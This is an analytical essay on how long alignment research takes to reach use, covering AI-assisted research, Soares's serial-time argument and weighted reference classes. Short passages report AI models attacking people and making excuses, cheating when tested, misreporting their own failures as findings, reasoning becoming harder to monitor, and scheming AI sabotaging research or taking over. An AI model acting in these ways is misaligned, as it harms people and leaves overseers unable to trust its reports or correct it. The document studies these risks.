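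Without agreed measures, developers have trouble comparing techniques, and researchers can spend years on results that nobody else accepts as progress. This probably lengthens the first two stretches of the lag, but it doesn't always stop a method from spreading. OpenAI adopted RLHF because people preferred its answers, even though there was no agreement on how to measure alignment. A shared measure can also mislead a whole field, as it would if everyone tried to reduce misbehaviour in a test that models recognise as a test.

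### When safety costs something

OpenAI doubts that the industry has solved its safety problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals.

The conflict can also arise inside a single training run. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 made excuses for its attacks because its training rewarded finishing tasks. Their evidence is indirect. If they are right, a simple fix might make the model give up more easily on legitimate work, and customers pay partly for its persistence.

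Safety and revenue don't always conflict. Few customers want an AI system that might attack strangers in their name, so companies have a commercial reason to fix that failure. But a technique that mainly protects against rare harm, or harm to people other than the customer, could take a long time to go from demonstration to use, as collision warnings did in aviation, or might never be used.

### Results that go out of date

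An alignment technique can become obsolete before anyone adopts it. Changes in newer models are already making one technique less effective. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers have developed ways to check this text for signs of harmful plans. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is substantially less useful for these checks than that of earlier models, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Developers already use this kind of monitoring, but a refinement that takes another five years might arrive when there is little useful reasoning left to monitor.

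Findings about particular models can go out of date even sooner. A post by peralice described models that kept cheating when it was obvious they were being tested. Four days later, Fable 5.2 prompted a new post.

Obsolescence makes slow research less likely to reach use, which also makes measured lags shorter. Suppose half of all results need 2 years to reach use and half need 10, and each year a change in model design makes 20% of the unused results obsolete. Of every 100 results, about 32 of the 50 fast ones and 5 of the 50 slow ones would reach use. A study of those 37 successes would find a median lag of 2 years, although half of all the results needed 10. The lags of successful alignment methods could be short partly because slower methods became obsolete before they reached use.

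Results in other fields also become obsolete, though usually more slowly, as when pests overcome a wheat variety's resistance or a better method replaces an old one. And some alignment results survive a change in how AI systems are designed. The 2017 paper on RLHF trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and the method became important only when researchers applied it to language models. Debate theory might last even longer, because its proofs don't depend on how the debaters are built. Such general results are less likely to become obsolete, but they may be further from use.

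### A deadline that research can move

A deadline means that only the early part of the distribution of lags counts, though it doesn't make the lag itself longer. The deadline may be less strict than it sounds. If the first very capable systems turn out to be harmless or easy to contain, a result that comes too late for them could still improve their successors. Deadlines can also differ between techniques. A method for supervising AI systems that write software is already urgent, while one for supervising systems far beyond human ability may have longer.

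Unlike a better wheat variety, an alignment technique can also shorten the time left for other research in its field. RLHF made language models much more useful, which helped attract customers and investment to AI. A technique that is adopted quickly can therefore leave less time for slower work. This matters less if the slower work can be sped up in other ways, such as by hiring more people.

### Whether more researchers can save time

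Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, thinks hiring more researchers would help much less than most people expect. He distinguishes work that many people can share from work that needs serial time, meaning years that have to pass one after another no matter how many researchers there are.

In Soares's simplified example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 consist of separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which four people could work on at the same time but nobody could finish before year 25. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If research that helps both alignment and AI progress brings AGI forward by two years, the 25-year pieces won't be finished in time, even if that research completes all the five-year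 pieces.

Soares thinks that observing how current models behave can mostly be divided among researchers, while finding the right concepts for a theory of minds mostly has to be done in sequence. In this account, mathematics and physics often advanced when one generation built on a flawed framework and the next, having grown up with it, saw how to replace it. If alignment needs three such rounds, a large workforce won't complete them in five years. Soares adds that leading alignment researchers rarely speed one another up because each new one tends to set off in a new direction, so if every direction takes 30 years, a hundred researchers will also need 30 years.

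The last argument is weaker if some research directions are much shorter than others, as Soares accepts they are. If each direction has a 5% chance of leading to a solution within ten years, 20 researchers working in independent directions have a 64% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The chance would be lower if they all lacked the same necessary idea.

One critic objected that the main claim assumes alignment needs a comprehensive theory. If practical know-how is enough to control systems of roughly human ability, researchers could improve it with each generation of models, perhaps with help from those models. Another critic pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial, while engineering often speeds up when a country puts more people on it, as in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't yet a well-defined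 engineering problem, so a large team would have little to build. Others argued that people reason badly about new subjects without experiments, so access to more capable models might shorten the conceptual work.

The histories of mathematics support Soares less than they first seem to. Most of the long lags came from waiting for a need or a machine, not from serial thinking. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found their method within about five months of Diffie and Hellman's paper. Riemannian geometry is a better example for Soares, because Einstein needed both Riemann's ideas of 1854 and the methods of calculation that Ricci-Curbastro summarised in print in 1892. But few people worked on the subject and none had a deadline, so the 38 years between those dates don't show how fast a determined effort could have gone.

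None of the studies of lags measured how much of the time was serial. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that larger research budgets eventually raised productivity, but did not show that they made each result arrive sooner. COVID-19 vaccine developers saved much time by running stages in parallel, but their problem was well defined and much of the science was already done. Serial time is probably a minor obstacle for a training method that researchers can test in many variations at once. It could be most of the lag for a general theory of agents, in which each step may depend on understanding the last, and this is a reason to doubt any plan to meet a five-year deadline by hiring more researchers.

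## How AI-assisted research could change the lag

Besides hiring more people, an organisation can have AI do some of the research. The lags measured in other fields come almost entirely from research that people did without this help, so they may be too long for alignment. How much too long depends on which stages AI speeds up. If the stages follow one another:

**total lag = L₁/s₁ + L₂/s₂ + … + Lₙ/sₙ**

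Each L is the length of a stage at human speed, and each s is how many times faster AI makes that stage. In Balas and Boren's figures for medicine, evidence takes 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, and the procedure it supports takes another 9.3 years to reach 50% use.

| Speed-up of first stage | Speed-up of second stage | Total lag in years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15.6 | None |
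| 10 times | None | 9.9 | 36% |
| Instant | None | 9.3 | 40% |
| None | 2 times | 11.0 | 30% |
| 10 times | 2 times | 5.3 | 66% |

Making the second stage 2.6 times faster would save as much time as making the first stage ten times faster. But AI can probably speed up the first stage more, because that stage involves finding, comparing and summarising trials, while the second depends on changing what people do. Thomson and colleagues point out that it takes time to build trust between partners and find local champions for a new practice.

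### Fast proofs and slow tests

In mathematics, AI has made some early stages very fast. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. In September, OpenAI had published an AI-generated solution to another famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. AI has also sped up long calculations. Matt von Hippel set AI companies a very hard calculation in theoretical physics, and Claude completed it about a month later (*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, 2026).

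Proving a result sooner doesn't necessarily bring practical use any closer. In 1976 Gary Miller published a quick test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers that form too. But software that generates RSA encryption keys didn't need the proof, because it has long used a randomised version of the test, which has a negligible chance of error whether or not the hypothesis is true.

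In most sciences, checking a result takes much longer than a day. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of almost seven hours a week. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026). Hall notes that the survey may have overrepresented frequent AI users because it recruited scientists through online panels.

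The backlog suggests that speeding up one stage can slow down the next, which the formula leaves out unless s can fall below 1. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 10 hypotheses a year and can test 10. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, 30 will be waiting after three years, and a new one will wait three years if the laboratory tests them in order. The laboratory could instead test only the most promising half. The lag would stay short, but p, the share of results that ever reach use, might fall because half the hypotheses would never be tested.

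In *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), economists at Anthropic estimate how much AI could raise scientific output on a fixed budget. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), they calculate that widespread use of current AI could roughly double output in computing and statistics and multiply it by 1.4 in chemistry. If AI could do everything except physical work, output could grow 15 to 16 times in computing and mathematics but only three to four times in laboratory sciences, where physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time.

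These are projections from a model, not measured gains. They also describe output, which can grow without any lag shrinking. A laboratory that runs twice as many projects at once doubles its output even if each project still takes five years.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Alignment researchers mostly run their experiments on computers, so AI should be able to help them more than it helps chemists. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, argue that a shortage of human researchers is what holds alignment back. They gave AI agents a small version of the problem of supervising a stronger system. A strong model learns from a weaker model's supervision, and the agents try to improve this measure:

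**share of gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)**

Anthropic reported an experiment that measured how much of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one training could recover. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, training that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days, and Claude agents then recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But both models were small, and The Decoder reports that the improvement vanished in production. AI made the demonstration much faster but didn't shorten the lag to use, because the method didn't carry over.

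A later experiment came closer to real use. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI acting as a researcher trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The trained model came close to the released model's scores with about 2,400 training examples, 100 to 1,000 times fewer than published methods for open models use. According to the paper, this result doesn't apply to alignment overall. Researchers had already worked out what to measure for these ten failures, but Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging".

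AI still does worse on open-ended research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A similar mistake in alignment research could make a good method look useless.

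The models are improving quickly, though. The best average score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the work over to the models.

### Leaving unfinished research for AI to complete

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that alignment theory can be worth starting even if people would need decades to finish it. People will be better able to direct future AI systems' research towards ideas that somebody has already begun to work out. Without such ideas, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this matters most for subjects such as decision theory and the general theory of agents, which have few immediate uses. His argument applies even if AI is certain to arrive soon.

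The argument for human theory work is more persuasive if the work helps direct AI research than if it only saves time. If AI can do theory 100 times faster than people, five years of human work saves it only about 18 days. To be worth much, the human work has to raise p, the probability that the AI finds something useful.

There is some evidence that human direction helps. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied AI agents creating benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how Claude connected a set of physics tools to ecology, population genetics and other fields. The connections were often correct but uninteresting at first, so Schwartz worked with specialists to steer the project towards questions that mattered to them.

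Replies to Nesov raised several objections:

- **Access.** AI researchers will pursue an idea only if somebody assigns it to them or they choose it themselves. One reply concluded that theorists need to convince the leaders of AI companies. Another answered that outsiders can use the models too, as long as one leading company sells access. But companies might reserve most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling their best models if these become too useful for cyberattacks.
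- **Bad ideas.** If the current theory of agents is mistaken, passing it on could entrench the mistake. Guidance on how to verify results might be more useful than a half-finished theory.
- **Trust.** The AI that finishes the research may itself be misaligned, in which case people can't simply accept its conclusions.
- **Motivated reasoning.** People who already work on long-term theory have an obvious reason to like the argument.

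The trust objection seems the most serious, because it applies even if the theory is sound and a company is willing to run the research. Nesov's argument still gives theorists a reason to write down their assumptions, open questions and tests for a good answer, because an incomplete idea that only its inventor understands would be little help to an AI.

One reply drew a comparison with research on ageing, where much of the work is collecting data on very slow processes. AI can't recover data that nobody recorded, so people should start collecting it now. This also applies to any alignment work that can't be sped up by doing more of it in parallel. The same reasoning suggests postponing projects that mostly need a lot of programming, since AI will soon make programming much less work.

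### Carlsmith's conditions for safe automation

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined what it would take to trust AI with alignment research. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in the field at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and that it would help people build one. People could still supervise the MVP's work.

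The first of Carlsmith's three conditions is evaluation, which means people must be able to tell good research from bad. They can judge the work itself, perhaps with help from other AI systems, or study the AI that produced it to see whether it is likely to do good work on tasks they can't check.

Some kinds of research are much easier to evaluate than others. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, often has a clear numerical measure of success. Much of alignment research is more like ordinary science, where researchers can test predictions or check proofs. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, where people can do little except think about whether an argument is right. Philosophers have a poor record of reaching agreement this way.

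This is a problem for Nesov's argument, because the theory people are least likely to finish without AI is often the hardest for them to check. In research on debate between AI models, a computer can check the proofs but not whether real models will behave like the idealised players. Carlsmith's answer is to automate the easier experimental work first and use it to improve methods for evaluating the rest.

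The second condition concerns scheming, in which an AI deliberately works against its overseers to gain power. A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hide how much it can do. Developers would have to either prevent scheming or get safe, expert-level research from an AI that schemes, an option Carlsmith calls "quite scary". *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current research agents can't reliably locate cheating in AI research, so using one agent to check another isn't yet a dependable safeguard.

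The third condition is that companies provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. An alignment MVP that arrives a week before the deadline might not help much.

### The race between the lag and the deadline

Automation will probably speed up capabilities research too, which would bring the deadline for alignment research closer. As one reply to Nesov put it, finishing alignment research sooner doesn't help if catastrophic AI is finished first.

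Suppose AI makes every successful alignment result reach use *a* times faster and makes the deadline arrive *c* times sooner. A result that would have taken L years now takes L/a, and a deadline T years away is now T/c years away. The result is in time if L is at most (a/c) × T, so the chance of use before the deadline becomes:

**p × G((a/c) × T)**

The chance that a result is used before the deadline therefore depends on the ratio a/c, the speed-up of the alignment lag divided by the speed-up of the deadline. The table applies this to the earlier example of 100 research results, where the chance of use is 6% within 5 years, 15% within 15 years and 24% within 30 years. The deadline is 15 years away before any speed-up.

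| Alignment speed-up (a) | Deadline speed-up (c) | Ratio (a/c) | Chance of use in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 24% |
| 10 | 30 | 1/3 | 6% |

In the second row, the lag falls by 90% but the chance of success doesn't change at all.

The speed-up *a* applies to the whole lag, so one slow stage can keep it low. For example, a technique that needs 12 years of research and then 3 years for every frontier developer to adopt it would arrive five years before a deadline 20 years away. If AI makes alignment research ten times faster and also cuts the time to the deadline tenfold, but adoption still takes 3 years, the technique takes 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 years and arrives more than two years after the deadline, which is now only 2 years away.

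Capabilities research also has slow stages, such as building data centres and completing large training runs, and AI can't yet do all of the thinking. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the improvement that the paper's technique did.

Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that companies also need to evaluate AI's work in capabilities research and other sciences, which gives them a commercial reason to solve part of the problem. But clear numerical measures make much of capabilities research easier to automate than alignment theory, which would push a/c below 1. Nobody has measured both speed-ups, so the size of the ratio is a guess.

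It also matters which research speeds up first. If capabilities research becomes ten times faster a year before alignment research does, a deadline that was eight years away could arrive in less than ten months, before alignment research has sped up.

Companies can raise the ratio by giving more of their AI researchers' time to alignment or by slowing capabilities research. Slowing down helps more once alignment research is fast. If AI makes that research ten times faster, a six-month pause in capabilities work allows as much alignment research as five years would today, as long as the AI researchers keep working during the pause.

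## Building a prior for alignment from historical lags

Some people have already used history to estimate how long alignment will take. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, replying to Soares's doubts about adding researchers, wrote that major new fields usually need at least 30 to 40 years to mature. In Miller's account, young researchers at first only add details to the founders' ideas, and it often takes 20 to 30 years before a new generation seriously criticises them. Miller put the age of alignment at 10 to 15 years and concluded that it needs at least another 25 to 35. (Subtracting those figures actually gives 15 to 30.)

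Miller offered no data beyond personal observation of academic fields. The estimate is also about when a field matures, and useful results can come before then. RLHF reached customers while alignment was still immature by Miller's estimate, and steam engines pumped water for a century before thermodynamics existed.

In 2026, a writer on the Alignment Forum compared alignment with older fields by person-years of effort instead of calendar years. The writer estimated that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years up to 1900, rocketry took 3.3 to 3.7 million up to the end of the Apollo programme, and alignment has taken 3,600 to 27,000 so far. Steam-engine safety reached alignment's current range between about 1870 and 1900, when the work was well advanced, while rocketry reached it between 1945 and 1954, when a Moon landing still looked decades away. The writer thought alignment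 was probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, and perhaps 10 to 20% done.

If 10 to 20% of the work is done, total effort has to grow five- to tenfold. At the field's current growth rate of about 20% a year, that would take roughly 9 to 13 years. But the writer calls the 10 to 20% a gut feeling, and the person-year figures come from AI models. One model estimated the effort spent on alignment at 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and another at 12,000 to 26,000. Both historical projects succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often such efforts fail. Counting person-years also assumes that more people can finish the work sooner, which Soares disputes.

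Neither estimate gives the chance that a particular piece of research will be used in time. To estimate that chance, we need p, the share of results that are ever used, and G(T), the share of those that are used within T years.

### Fitting a curve to the medical lag

The best-known medical lags with a published spread come from the 2008 study of highly cited treatments, which had a median of 24 years and quartiles of 14 and 44. To get from these three numbers to the share that arrive within five years, we have to assume a shape for the distribution. A reasonable choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve. It allows no negative lags and has a long tail of slow cases:

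**G(t) = Φ((ln t − ln m)/σ)**

Here m is the median, σ measures the spread, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The quartiles of a bell curve are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, so σ is ln(44/14)/1.35, or 0.85. For a lag of five years, (ln 5 − ln 24)/0.85 is −1.85, and about 3% of a bell curve lies below that. The same calculation gives 15% for ten years and 0.2% for two.

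The figures for short deadlines are extrapolations. A quarter of the treatments took less than 14 years, but we can't tell from the quartiles how many took less than five. Fitting the curve to the median and lower quartile alone gives 2.5% within five years, and using the upper quartile instead of the lower gives 4%.

The choice of treatments matters more. According to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, the median lag was 17 years for treatments whose benefits held up and 44 years for those that later studies contradicted or found weaker. Some treatments in the second group, such as vitamin E, had been available for decades before anyone claimed they had large benefits. With a median of 17 years and the same σ, 7.5% of successes arrive within five years. The start point matters too. When the researchers counted from the first description of any drug in the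 same class, the median was 27 years and the quartiles were 21 and 50, which cuts the five-year share to 0.4%.

We also need a value for p. Of the 101 promising discoveries in the earlier study of basic research, five had led to a licensed treatment after about 21 years. On the 24-year curve, 44% of eventual successes would have arrived by then, so p would be about 5% / 0.44, or 11%. This estimate is rough because it mixes two end points, a licence and a famous paper, so we round p to 10%. The chance of use within ten years is then 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%. That is close to the 2.5% for therapies entering animal tests, which came from different data.

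### Two faster comparisons

Computing has shorter lags. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied patents that cite research on human-computer interaction, the design of technology that people use directly. Patents had cited 20% of the papers from four leading conferences. These papers were on average 10.5 years old when cited, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. A lognormal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a median of 8.8 years and a σ of 0.59.

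This curve probably overstates the time to a paper's first citation, because it uses the age of every paper a patent cites. But it may understate how long research takes to reach use, since a patent can cite a paper that its inventor never used.

The responsible-AI papers that Septiandri and colleagues studied provide a rough check on the curve. Patents had cited about 6% of them after at most eight years. With p at 20%, the curve predicts 1.8% after four years and 8.7% after eight, which is compatible with their result.

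Alignment's own record is a closer match but contains very few cases. Of three prominent proposals from 2016 to 2018, only RLHF seems to have reached a leading model, after about 4.6 years. Daniel Kokotajlo would call this an analogy rather than a reference class, which needs a larger sample and closer similarity according to his *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk). We can't estimate a spread from one success, so the table uses the medical σ of 0.85.

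### Weighting the comparisons

To combine the three, give each one a weight equal to the probability that it is the right guide to a new project. The weights have to add up to one:

**chance of use within T years = w₁ × p₁ × G₁(T) + w₂ × p₂ × G₂(T) + w₃ × p₃ × G₃(T)**

The deadlines in the table are illustrative, but the shortest and longest, 2 and 10 years, match the range in which the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop. The results illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

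| Comparison | p | Median lag | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatments | 10% | 24 years | 0.02% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Human-computer interaction | 20% | 8.8 years | 0.1% | 3.4% | 12% |
| Three alignment proposals | 33% | 4.6 years | 5.5% | 18% | 27% |
| Weights of 45%, 45% and 10% | | | 0.6% | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| Equal weights | | | 1.9% | 7.2% | 14% |

In the fourth row, the alignment proposals have a weight of only 10% but supply about 90% of the two-year chance. The answer for a short deadline therefore depends mostly on how much we trust those three cases.

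Doubling every p doubles every result, and p can vary a lot within one field. Patents had cited 60 to 80% of papers from the most technical of the four conferences. Using that share as p would raise the five-year chance in the second row to between 10 and 14%. Patents were much less likely to cite theory and research on social behaviour. The right p might therefore be much higher for a new training method than for a proof about idealised debaters.

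Extra time helps most when research is slow to reach use. Moving the deadline from five years to ten makes medical research almost five times as likely to reach use in time, but the alignment proposals only 1.5 times as likely.

Tom Davidson weighted several historical comparisons in this way in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036. The central estimate was 8%, but other choices Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. Davidson set the starting weights by intuition and acknowledged that different people using the method would get different results.

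Davidson then adjusted the weights according to how well each model had predicted the lack of AGI so far. We could do the same for research lags. Suppose we start with equal weights and follow a new alignment proposal for eight years. The three comparisons give it a 1%, 9% and 25% chance of use in that time. If developers adopt it, the weights become about 3%, 25% and 72%. If they don't, the weights change only slightly, to 37%, 34% and 28%. After ten such failures and no successes, they would be about 66%, 29% and 4%. Anyone who kept a public list of alignment proposals, chosen before their outcomes were known, could replace much of the intuition with data.

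### Choosing the class that gives the answer you want

Critics call arguments over which comparison to use "reference class tennis". Someone who wants a pessimistic answer chooses medicine, an opponent chooses software, and neither learns anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, thinks reference classes work well when the new case is no more unusual than the old ones, as when estimating how long Christmas shopping will take. He says that people who predict events 20 years ahead using one of a hundred possible classes already assume their conclusion when they choose the class.

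This is a fair objection to quoting a single figure. Medicine and alignment probably differ more than any two drugs do, so we can't conclude from the medical median that alignment "takes 24 years".

The objection is weaker when several classes are shown side by side. Freitas-Groff did this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* for the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2070, and got estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff argues that the spread is itself informative, because some classes are more plausible than others and readers can see which ones produce a high or low answer. In the table above, the five-year chance runs from 0.3% to 18%. Only the three alignment proposals put it above 4%, so anyone who expects a higher chance has to rely on them or find a better class. Morris and colleagues similarly concluded that a single average for medical lags may be neither possible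 nor desirable.

The spread still depends on which cases someone chooses to include. Adding the DARPA programmes, two thirds of which passed a product to the armed forces within about ten years, would raise the top of the ten-year range from 27% to 67%. DARPA was able to choose problems that were nearly ready to solve, but a reader who saw only the wider range wouldn't know that.

The weights are also open to criticism. Kokotajlo objects to forecasters who average several methods with intuitive weights and claim that forecasting research supports this. Kokotajlo doesn't think the results of forecasting tournaments support the practice.

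*Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 post by a forecaster with tournament experience, points out that every reference class depends on some model of how the world works. For example, a forecaster could estimate how long North Korea's leader will live from the country's life expectancy, from the ages at which his relatives died, or from the fates of other dictators. In the comments, the forecaster argues that understanding the causes first, and then using reference classes for parts of the problem, helps more than choosing better weights for the reference classes.

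We could build a prior for alignment by estimating each stage of the lag from the field that most resembles alignment at that stage. The time from an idea to a demonstration might come from computing, and the time from first use to use by every developer might come from industries with only a few large firms. But few studies report how much the length of each stage varies, so there isn't yet enough data to do this well.

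### When the deadline is uncertain

The table treats the deadline as known. If it isn't, we have to average over the possible dates, as in the earlier example with deadlines of 5 and 30 years.

Uncertainty of a few years in the deadline makes little difference. If the deadline is equally likely to be any whole number of years from 2 to 10, the medical comparison gives an average chance of 0.6%, compared with 0.5% for a fixed deadline of six years.

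A wider range has more effect. Forethought considers scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, about 1, 9 and 19 years after December 2026. Suppose the three scenarios are equally likely and each date is a deadline.

| Comparison | G(1) | G(9) | G(19) | Average | G at the average date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatments | 0.01% | 12% | 39% | 17% | 14% |
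| Human-computer interaction | 0.01% | 51% | 90% | 47% | 56% |

These figures cover only successes, so they still have to be multiplied by p. Uncertainty about the deadline raises the medical figure, as it did for slow farm research, but lowers the figure for human-computer interaction. Most successes in that field would arrive by the average date, and an early deadline would exclude almost all of them. Using only the average date could therefore underrate slow research and overrate faster research.

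In the medical row, about three quarters of the chance comes from the 2045 scenario. There are still reasons to concentrate on 2027, since fewer people are preparing for it and the danger of AI seizing power may be greater. But Forethought argues that short timelines aren't obviously where effort matters most, because preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well, and a very fast transition could leave a few people with extreme power. Its two researchers estimated that, if AI doesn't take over, the future would be worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. They estimated a lower value for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments might have more influence by then.

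Weighting each scenario by these values lowers the 2045 scenario's share of the medical chance from 76% to between 62% and 67%, and the 2027 scenario still contributes almost nothing. The researchers say a different scenario could easily have come first if they had made the estimates on another day, but no plausible change would make research with a 24-year median lag useful by the end of 2027.

They do think that experienced researchers who can start immediately may reduce the risk of takeover most if AI arrives soon. That is a good reason for those researchers to work on techniques that are nearly ready, but it doesn't justify a project whose results would almost certainly come too late.
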